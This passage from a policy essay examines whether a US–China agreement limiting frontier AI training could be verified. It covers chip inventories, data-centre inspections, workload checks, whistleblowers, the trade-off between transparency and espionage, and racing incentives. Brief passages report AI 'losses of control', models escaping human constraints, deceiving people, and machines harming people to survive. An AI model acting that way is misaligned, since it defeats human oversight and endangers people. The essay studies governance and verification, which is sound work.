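A rival therefore passes the test if A has a 0.40 chance per period of detecting its cheating, because the left side is then 0.66. If the chance is 0.15, the left side is 0.33 and the rival fails. A rival that kept trying until it succeeded or got caught would succeed about 22% of the time at the higher detection chance and about 43% at the lower one.

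A needs a much higher chance of detection when success can come quickly. If the chance of success per period doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the detection chance A needs rises from 0.26 to 0.66. This hurts the prospects for AI agreements, because a frontier training run takes only months.

The model may also underestimate how tempting it would be to cheat on an AI agreement. Countries usually want others to know when they test a nuclear weapon, but one that had secretly trained a better AI system for hacking might prefer to hide it. A would then be less likely to find out about a successful violation.

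### Why inspectors may not solve the problem

Suppose A's own intelligence gives it only a 0.15 chance of detecting cheating by B, and B admits inspectors, who raise that chance to 0.40. If the inspectors learned nothing except whether B was cheating, the deal would now work. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring reveals no other information, some level of it can always support a deal, however tempting cheating is.

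But suppose the inspectors also notice weaknesses that A could exploit in an arms race, so that A would get 14 from the race instead of 13.5, and B would get 4.5 instead of 5. The deal survives narrowly. B can always expel the inspectors and start to arm, which is worth about 5.5 to it, so a deal has to give B at least that much. This leaves A at most 14.5, still more than the 14 it could get by breaking the deal.

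If the inspectors learn enough to raise A's arms-race payoff to 15, A gains more by exploiting what it has learned than it could from any deal. B foresees this and refuses the inspections. A then can't tell whether B is cheating, and both states arm although each would have preferred a deal.

### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman compare the theory with three sets of negotiations. The clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but his officials kept obstructing international inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was then trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials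 discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off. That seems too confident, because the US government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. The evidence that fear of spying made Iraq resist inspections is much stronger.

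Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track it. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The head of its navy ministry worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

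The third test is the Cold War, when American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in 1972, after satellites became good enough to count silos. The INF Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could lose track of. The United States at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. For one Soviet factory, the United States devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

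The INF case fits the theory, but the Soviet military's secrets were no less valuable than before. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger and that much of what they were protecting was waste and incompetence. So how severe the trade-off looks depends partly on who is judging it and how much they want a deal.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment used under the INF Treaty to distinguish missile types by the neutrons they emitted. Experts on both sides could check the results against a physical standard. No comparable instrument can measure whether an AI model is dangerous, and researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence that all their colleagues would accept.

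### Is the United States easier to observe than China?

Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside. They also expect such societies to lose less by admitting inspectors, because journalists will already have published much of what an inspector might notice. China should therefore be able to monitor American AI development more easily than the United States can monitor China's.

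Chinese officials can learn much about American commercial AI from public sources. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, flew over xAI's data centre in Memphis and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public years of private emails between the company's founders, and California's investigation made public OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control.

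The Chinese government has been making such research harder. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. A revised counter-espionage law took effect that July and covers any documents or data related to national security. In 2024 a revised state secrets law added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. An analyst who used Chinese business records to estimate how many chips a laboratory had could now plausibly be breaking the law.

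Company disclosures differ less between the two countries. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so it reports its capital spending to American investors much as Microsoft does. The AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax published prospectuses when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. But outsiders cannot tell from a company's total spending where its chips are or what they are used for.

American and Chinese employees who see something wrong are in very different positions. California's frontier AI law protects those who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new virus. His case would probably discourage a Chinese engineer who discovered a secret training run from reporting it.

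*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports a count by the research group Epoch AI that gives a rough measure of what outsiders can find. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, it located the data centres that house 15% of the total. An intelligence agency could find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used only public sources.

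Satellites work equally well over both countries, but they reliably detect only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would take almost ten months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in both Chinese and American rules. Anyone trying to cheat faster than that would need a facility that satellites could find, or several smaller ones working together.

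A smaller facility can still produce an important model. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, the basis of the system that alarmed American investors in January 2025, on 2,048 chips in about two months. Satellites can reliably detect only clusters at least five times that size.

Spies could find out more, and China may have the advantage here too. The New York Times reported that China killed or imprisoned about 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

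### Secret programmes and published models

The United States is much less open about secret government work. Its air force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft from 1981 and did not acknowledge it until 1988. Journalists described the National Security Agency's enormous data centre in Utah while it was being built, but they could not find out which programs would run there.

American openness would help China check an agreement that covered only commercial training runs. Military and intelligence projects would be harder to check, because the US government can classify their budgets, the purpose of their buildings and everything their staff do. Congress and the press would help somewhat, but they have sometimes taken years to learn about such projects themselves.

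Chinese companies are more open than leading American ones about finished models. Many publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download and test the models. American officials have tested DeepSeek's models this way. OpenAI, by contrast, has not disclosed the size of its main models or how much computation it used to train them since GPT-4 in 2023.

Outsiders can also use published details to estimate how much computation went into a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters in use by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. DeepSeek said that V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or one-thirtieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

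This evidence is available only after training has finished, and outsiders have to rely on the company's own figure for the amount of data. A developer could also publish one model and keep a better one private. The publication licences that Beijing proposed in October may reduce even this evidence.

On balance, American commercial AI is easier to observe than Chinese commercial AI, but military projects are hard to observe in both countries. This would make negotiations awkward, because American officials would need more access to China than Chinese officials would need to the United States. Beijing would bear the burden of inspections that mostly benefited Washington. Coe and Vaynman found the same pattern in the Cold War, when the more open United States usually asked for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

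### What would inspectors learn by accident?

American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would learn how well US export controls were working. A list of its chips would show how many Nvidia processors had been smuggled in and how much progress China had made in producing its own chips. If the inspectors found few good chips, Washington would know that the controls were hurting China and might tighten them. China therefore has the same reason to keep inspectors out that Britain had in 1932, which is to hide any shortage.

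Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might learn how the leading laboratories connect their chips and organise training, which is some of the world's most valuable commercial knowledge. They might also see work for the Pentagon, which rents computing from the same large cloud companies that serve commercial customers.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why such accidents are likelier with some technologies than others. Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies on two properties:

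- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. If the two look alike, monitoring has to be more intrusive.
- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector may learn about other things.

Long-range missiles were easy to limit by the 1970s because they had few other uses and stood in silos that looked nothing like civilian launch sites. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but countries have accepted inspections because nuclear sites are isolated and inspecting them reveals little about the rest of the armed forces. Warships are part of a huge industry, but spies can recognise them without going aboard.

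American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. The Soviet side wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. The Reagan administration thought that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much about its other spacecraft.

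Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in this worst group too, because military and civilian systems can run almost identical code, and both armies and companies will use AI for nearly everything. Their pessimism applies to the promises about human control of weapons that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, because an inspector would have to examine the weapons' software to verify those promises. It applies less to a limit on training. Daley puts large training clusters between missiles and biotechnology, because they are industrial installations that outsiders can find, but the same chips may serve researchers, customers and spies.

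### Ways to check an AI agreement

Two long studies compare methods for verifying an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon each method could be ready. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that worries about extinction from AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could eventually detect violations even if the others failed. It relies on published research and 18 expert interviews because nobody has yet tried most of these methods against a government determined to cheat.

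The times in the table come from Scher and Thiergart and assume that governments want the system to work.

| Method | What it could show | Time needed | What it needs from domestic law or politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns declared chips, and where they are | Under a year | A legal duty on owners to report |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Technically possible now | A right of entry for foreign inspectors |
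| Location signals from chips | Whether a chip has moved | At least two years | Little, but both sides have to trust the hardware |
| Workload checks | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | Mostly years of research | A duty to keep records, and protection for trade secrets |
| Interviews | Contradictions between what staff say and what their employer declared | Under a year | Staff who can speak without fear |
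| Whistleblower programme | Violations that insiders know about | Under a year | Legal protection, including for talking to foreigners |

Journalists can help an inspector decide where to look, and a whistleblower whom officials ignore can go to a journalist instead, though none of the methods strictly requires a free press.

**Chip inventories.** Each country would declare its AI chips, and inspectors would check a random sample. If 5% of the chips on a list were missing, checking 60 at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Inspectors could then install cameras to make sure chips did not leave. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

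Inspecting a sample of listed chips cannot reveal chips that were left off the list. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on supervising known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous models come to need less computation, because those models could then be developed in small facilities that look like ordinary buildings.

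To inspect data centres, foreign inspectors would need a right to enter private property, which both countries already grant for chemical plants. They could do some checks remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests checking exported chips through live video tours in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. It argues that export controls could be used to test methods that a later AI agreement would need. This would be useful, but Chinese companies might come to see the same methods as tools for keeping chips away from them.

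Chips could also report their locations by measuring how long signals take to travel to servers in known places. Trust is the main difficulty. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors", after American lawmakers had proposed mandatory location tracking. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that both governments could inspect and then attach to existing chips.

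**Workload checks.** An inspector who has found 10,000 chips still has to work out whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. One method has four steps:

1. The developer keeps records of its work, including copies of the model at different stages of training.
2. The inspector picks a few stretches of that work at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats them and compares the results with the records.
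4. The inspector adds up the computing time that the verified work would have needed, and checks that too little is left over for a secret training run.

The trusted computer, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", is the hard part because it would hold some of the developer's most valuable secrets. They are more hopeful about a cruder method that requires no access to code. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering questions requires much less communication. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. The chips could then still serve customers but not efficiently train a frontier model together.

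This would reveal very little, and it would work as well in a closed country as in an open one. It would suit a halt to training better than a ceiling on it, because a company that is allowed to train some models needs its chips connected.

Baker and colleagues' other technical layers are sensors that measure chips' power use, devices that copy data passing between chips, and security features inside the chips. They think a determined government could probably get around all three until research advances substantially. Funding for that research has been small. They list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading approach, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider group of projects announced in 2025.

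**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Baker and colleagues' remaining layers are interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, all of which depend on people. Frontier models have needed large teams. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Any of these contributors might reveal a violation, as might a builder, an electrician or a chip supplier.

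A whistleblower in a country with heavy surveillance could not safely use email. Baker and colleagues suggest that employers send staff on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control, and that all visits last the same amount of time, so that nobody can tell who said something important. Rewards could also help. The US financial regulator, the SEC, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023.

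Methods that rely on employees to talk to inspectors need the least technology but depend the most on domestic law. American law protects many people who report wrongdoing to American authorities, but an engineer who told Chinese inspectors about a classified project could go to prison. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about one could face a death sentence for espionage. Both countries would have to make an exception to their secrecy laws, and employees would have to believe that the exception would protect them and their families. American employees would have more reason to believe it, since they could go to court or to a newspaper if the government broke its promise.

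A government could also give a secret project to a small group of loyal people. This will get easier as AI does more of the work of building AI. A violation that once needed hundreds of engineers may soon need far fewer, though Baker and colleagues expected some people, such as managers and maintenance staff, to remain involved.

The verification methods that could be ready within a year depend heavily on declarations that governments can enforce and on employees who feel safe enough to talk. China would learn more about the United States from these methods than the United States would learn about China. Technical methods would make what each country learns more equal, but most don't work yet.

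### Better monitoring, better spying

AI might make verification easier by searching satellite images for disguised data centres, or comparing a company's records with its electricity use, much faster than human analysts could. But Daley argues that this can also make an agreement harder to reach, because software that finds violations in a rival's data can find other secrets in it.

Even if China gave American inspectors only a monthly total of the computing time used at each large data centre, those totals could be combined with job adverts, research papers and satellite images. Together, they might reveal when a laboratory would finish its next model, how often its equipment broke down, and how fast China could expand its computing in a crisis. China would also have to consider what the United States might work out from the same data in five years, with better AI.

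In the invented example above, the deal survived when inspectors raised A's detection chance to 0.40 and its arms-race payoff to 14. If better software raised the detection chance to 0.60 and A's payoff to 15, the deal would fail, because A would gain more from exploiting what it had learned than from any agreement B could accept.

Daley describes a feedback loop that may follow. The inspected government restricts the data it provides. The other side becomes less certain about compliance, and opponents of the agreement in that country use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks make the inspected government more afraid of spying, so it restricts its data further. Opponents of the test ban treaty used such doubts in the Senate in 1999, and opponents of an AI agreement could raise similar doubts about small training runs.

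The loop isn't inevitable. Vaynman's earlier article *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* distinguishes between information that a state collects itself and information that its rival hands over. If AI helped the United States find data centres in its own satellite images, China would lose little by signing an agreement, because the United States would be collecting those images anyway. Daley's warning applies mainly to the records, sensors and visits that only an agreement would provide.

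For those, Daley recommends "filterability". The system should separate the answer to the agreed question from all other information, and let the inspected country check what its rival collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole data centre when the inspectors work for a government that wants the secrets inside.

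## Do institutions matter if the two countries' interests conflict?

A government that would rather win than have both sides stop has no use for inspectors, however discreet. In the invented scores used earlier, joint restraint was worth 10. A government that could get 12 by continuing while its rival stopped would never hold back, no matter how much it trusted that rival. Many people in Washington talk about AI as if winning were worth more than joint restraint. If they are right, it hardly matters that a treaty needs 67 Senate votes or that a Chinese province might hide a data centre, because neither government would agree to a limit strict enough to be worth breaking.

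### What if the winner takes everything?

On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

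Members of Trump's cabinet had been making the same argument for months. In June, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who now leads the talks with China, has said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

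Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view, but they set out the reasoning behind it carefully. They find four assumptions in it:

- Someone could soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every intellectual task.
- A country that controlled AGI while its rivals did not could dominate them, by force if necessary.
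- A country's security and prosperity therefore depend on who gets there first.
- The rival is racing too, or soon will be.

In a simple model, each country scores 3 if neither races to build advanced AI and 2 if both do. A country that races alone scores 4, and its rival scores 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because it earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and score 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

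This reasoning counts against some agreements much more than others. A hotline puts neither country at a disadvantage in the race, which is presumably why Trump and Xi could accept one within two weeks of Trump's remarks. Daley thinks competitors might also warn each other of large training runs, as long as neither expects a small temporary lead to become permanent. A competitor that was ahead and did expect this would weaken its advantage by giving warning, and it would have even less reason to accept a ceiling or a halt.

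### What the chip controls suggest

American policy on chips fits the racing view well. The Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already provide more than that amount have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

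The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials may have set the limit low partly to stop companies from splitting a large training run among many sites. But preventing dangerous training runs would not by itself require restricting so much ordinary computing. The rule looks like an attempt to hold back Chinese AI in general, though it exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

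The administration also overcame some of the domestic obstacles that could delay a safety agreement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, and had supported a bill that would have given it authority over such services. It also describes signs that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. The White House went ahead without the bill. Doubtful legal authority and a divided bureaucracy may not stop a president who wants a policy enough.

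### How large a lead is enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down without giving up the American lead. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he wants their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. But in a second essay, on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

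Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allows, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports chip restrictions and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which is training one model on another's answers without permission.

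ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones. If American laboratories dropped to half speed while Chinese ones kept their pace, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month, and China would draw level after about 13 months. By then the slowdown would have given safety researchers about six and a half extra months. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", but on his own reasoning, democracies can't gain that much time by themselves unless their lead roughly doubles.

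ChinaTalk gives reasons to think American companies could slow down more safely than it may appear. Chinese laboratories learn from American models and copy methods that American laboratories have shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies kept each new model private for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Giving up computing power might also set a laboratory back less than expected, because each advance takes many times more computation than the last. If each step took ten times as much, a laboratory that lost half its chips would fall back by only about a third of a step.

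Nobody can observe how Chinese laboratories would have progressed without American ones, so the estimate of 13 or 14 months is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, the United States could impose some restraint on its own companies without an agreement. That would lessen the conflict of interests but also give Washington less reason to negotiate.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would satisfy Washington. When people there told Qian in late 2026 that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, none could say clearly how far. Qian thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

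According to Qian, Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is about to catch up, many of them weak, and their worry comes more from anxiety than from evidence. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. A few prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

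Nobody has defined how large a lead should be, which is a serious problem for Amodei's argument because a government that can't say what lead it needs can always postpone slowing down. Wanting a large lead may still be rational, since benchmarks measure only the models that outsiders can test, and a government that fears a secret programme will want some protection against it. Kyle Chan suggested that Trump may have allowed talks with China because he was confident of America's lead. If so, a lead can sometimes make cooperation easier.

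### Could the winner lose too?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept all four assumptions for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is a mistake. A country in a hurry takes less care, so it is more likely to build a system it can't control. A rival that expects to lose may attack before the race is over. Whoever controls AGI may also abuse it. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who dismisses one still has to consider the others.

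The prisoner's dilemma can disappear if the danger is large enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores show only which outcomes countries prefer, but treating them as real quantities illustrates the point. Suppose that a catastrophe scores −10 and that a country that races has a 10% chance of causing one. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10, or 2.6, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. Racing against a rival that is also racing is worth 0.8, still better than 0. (This leaves out the harm from the rival's own accidents.)

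The best choice now depends on what the rival will do. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. Credible promises and inspections can help it reach that confidence. If the chance of catastrophe were only 5%, however, racing alone would be worth 3.3, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether institutions matter therefore depends partly on how dangerous frontier AI is, and on whether leaders believe it. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax, so he has little reason to prefer joint restraint to racing alone. Beliefs about danger are similarly important in a model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, as described by The New Indian Express. In the model, the leading country can pause while the one behind it sprints to overtake. According to the newspaper's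 columnist, greater fear of catastrophe stops the country behind from sprinting, but having fewer chips does not.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing down would delay safety research too. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out serious cyberattacks, but that current models already give researchers plenty to learn from.

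Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a country might be right to race if its rival were certain to do so. But they think neither country can be certain that the other will race, and that each can influence the other's choice. In 2025, they also doubted that the two countries were racing to AGI yet. American officials now talk as if the race were well under way, which could make Chinese restraint less likely.

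### Interests, or beliefs about the rival?

People who say conflicting interests make an agreement impossible often combine claims about AI with claims about China, though the two need different evidence.

| Claim | What kind of claim it is | What could change people's minds |
|---|---|---|
| The leader in AI will dominate everyone else | About interests: the value of winning | Whether countries that fall behind keep catching up |
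| A race could end in disaster for the winner too | About interests: the cost of racing | Accidents, and evidence on whether developers can control their models |
| China would press on if America slowed down | A belief about China's intentions | What Chinese developers do when American ones slow down |
| China could hide a forbidden training run | A belief about China's institutions | Better monitoring, and China's record under other agreements |
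| China's government must not lead in AI | Both | How Beijing uses the power it already has |

Chinese officials may hold similar beliefs about the United States, for example that Washington wants to keep China behind or that the next president will abandon any agreement. A well-designed agreement could reduce fears of hidden training runs or broken promises, but it could do very little to change the belief that the leader in AI will dominate the world.

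The last claim in the table shows why interests and institutions are hard to separate, since in this case a difference in political institutions helps create the conflict of interests. Anthropic argued in a 2026 paper about AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead because the countries in front can shape the rules for AI. Many Americans fear a Chinese lead because of what a one-party state would do with it. If Britain were about to overtake the United States, the US government would probably worry much less, even if the AI systems were identical.

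Some of these beliefs also suit the companies that promote them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China since 2017 to argue for government contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. It argues that the idea may rest on a misunderstanding of China's aims. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most important factor within America's control for keeping its lead. He may well be right, and some companies that warn about a race are sincere, but Anthropic would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

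### Is domestic politics the obstacle?

Coe and Vaynman don't think conflicting interests alone can explain arms races. States build weapons to get a better share of whatever they are arguing over, but they could agree on that same share without building the weapons, and both would save money. Something else must prevent the bargain, and Coe and Vaynman argue that it is usually the transparency-security trade-off.

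Their argument is less encouraging for AI than for tanks. A country that expected to dominate the world would want something of comparable value in return for giving up that chance, and it is hard to think of anything China could offer the US.

Coe and Vaynman also reject an older view that domestic politics is the most important obstacle to arms control. They argue that it causes trouble "only because" monitoring is so dangerous. Each government refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks, who then have good reason to oppose the agreement.

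The political scientist Nancy Gallagher gives domestic actors a more independent role in *The Politics of Verification* (1999). As Daley summarises her argument, detection and evasion both have technical limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. The numbers of inspections that the US and the Soviet Union proposed in the test ban talks of the early 1960s were not based on technical calculations. Opponents of a ban also exploited real uncertainty about decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. They assumed that everything would go well for the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to cheat and what would happen to a country that got caught.

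If monitoring improves without becoming more dangerous, Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that opposition should shrink, while Gallagher's implies that determined opponents may demand more. The test ban treaty offers some support for Gallagher's theory. Its monitoring network has grown greatly since the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, yet the Senate has never voted on it again. But Coe and Vaynman's theory can also explain the deadlock, because the network can still miss small explosions, and the on-site inspections that might settle doubts about them carry a risk of spying.

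Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted inspections under the INF Treaty after Soviet politics changed, even though the country had the same secrets to protect. That fits Gallagher's theory, though Coe and Vaynman could reply that Soviet leaders had changed their estimate of the danger.

The value of the weapon can confuse any such comparison. In December 1974, the Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention by 90 votes to none, even though it included no inspections. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons and didn't think them very useful. Senators therefore accepted almost no verification, as Gallagher's theory allows. But Coe and Vaynman's theory allows it too, because poor detection matters less when cheating seems to bring little advantage. (The Soviet Union went on to cheat on an enormous scale.)

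Private records would help distinguish between the theories better than votes do. If senators who publicly called a treaty unverifiable privately thought the monitoring was good enough, that would support Gallagher. If officials who wanted a treaty turned down inspections because they feared what a rival would learn, that would support Coe and Vaynman.

AI may eventually provide a more direct test. Restricting the connections between groups of chips would reveal very little and make it hard to train a frontier model. If engineers made this reliable and security agencies on both sides accepted it as safe, Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that much of the opposition in Congress and in China's security services should fade. If the same people then found new reasons to object, better technology would not be enough, and negotiators would have to persuade or outvote them.

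### How much do the two countries worry about the same things?

Conflicting interests would matter less if leaders in both countries feared losing control of AI. Several studies have looked for this shared fear in public documents.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* analyzes 44 documents line by line in their original languages, marking what each passage said about risks and how to govern them. It rates the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak, and finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country was telling its own people, which makes the results more credible.

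But the strong overlap included matters such as reliability and openness with users about how a system works. Governments can share those concerns without being willing to limit their most capable models. The sample also had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and many came from companies. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, less than a year before Vice President JD Vance declared that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

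*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) looks more directly at catastrophic risk. It reports warnings from Chinese scientists about intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and about machines that harm people to survive. It also quotes a group of US senators who warned that AI could help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons.

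These quotations show that the fears exist in both countries, but not how common they are, because Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged the risks. Most of the Chinese speakers were academics, who may advise the government but do not decide policy. The clearest official Chinese warning came from TC260's security requirements for chatbots, which mentioned dangerous abilities but set no test for them.

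In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, went much further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who traced the origins of China's earlier AI rules, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

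The Qiushi essay is better evidence of official concern than a professor's speech, because party officials read the journal to learn what they may say and what they should take seriously. But Qiushi publishes scholars' arguments as well as Xi's speeches, and an essay there doesn't commit the government to anything. The essay may also serve a diplomatic purpose, because Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and a warning about a global danger supports that position.

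China can also take the danger seriously and still distrust American proposals to reduce it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the party-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to restrain China "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The suspicion was not unreasonable, since Amodei does want tighter chip controls on China.

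### What can official texts reveal?

Official texts have to be read differently in the two countries. Americans publish many contradictory statements, so Chinese analysts can see the disagreements but may struggle to tell which side will win. Within three months in 2026, Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, promised "joint guardrails" with Xi, and led an administration that was reportedly approving models before release. His statements were a poor guide to what his officials would do. Chinese analysts would learn more from the bills in Congress, the chip rules and the companies' dealings with the government.

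China publishes fewer disagreements than the United States, and a document's rank matters more there. A decision by the party's Central Committee carries more weight than a ministry's plan, and a ministry's plan more than a journal essay. In a 2024 resolution, the Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Such instructions can lead to action, as the committee's 2020 call for measures on recommendation algorithms did. But official plans can also stall. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan listed a draft AI law, and China still has no such law.

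The published line also conceals arguments among Chinese officials. An American reader can't easily tell whether the Qiushi essay reflects the leadership's settled view or one side of a debate. Qian warns that Americans often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements when they assess China's AI industry. They could make the same mistake about safety by assuming that Beijing is ready to restrain its own laboratories because it warns about losing control of AI.

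Governments would be more convincing if they gave something up. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but neither government is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run. If Beijing held back a leading Chinese model because its developer could not show that people would stay in control of it, American officials would have much better evidence of China's intentions than any essay. Chinese officials could draw a similar conclusion if Washington delayed a model that would have extended America's lead.

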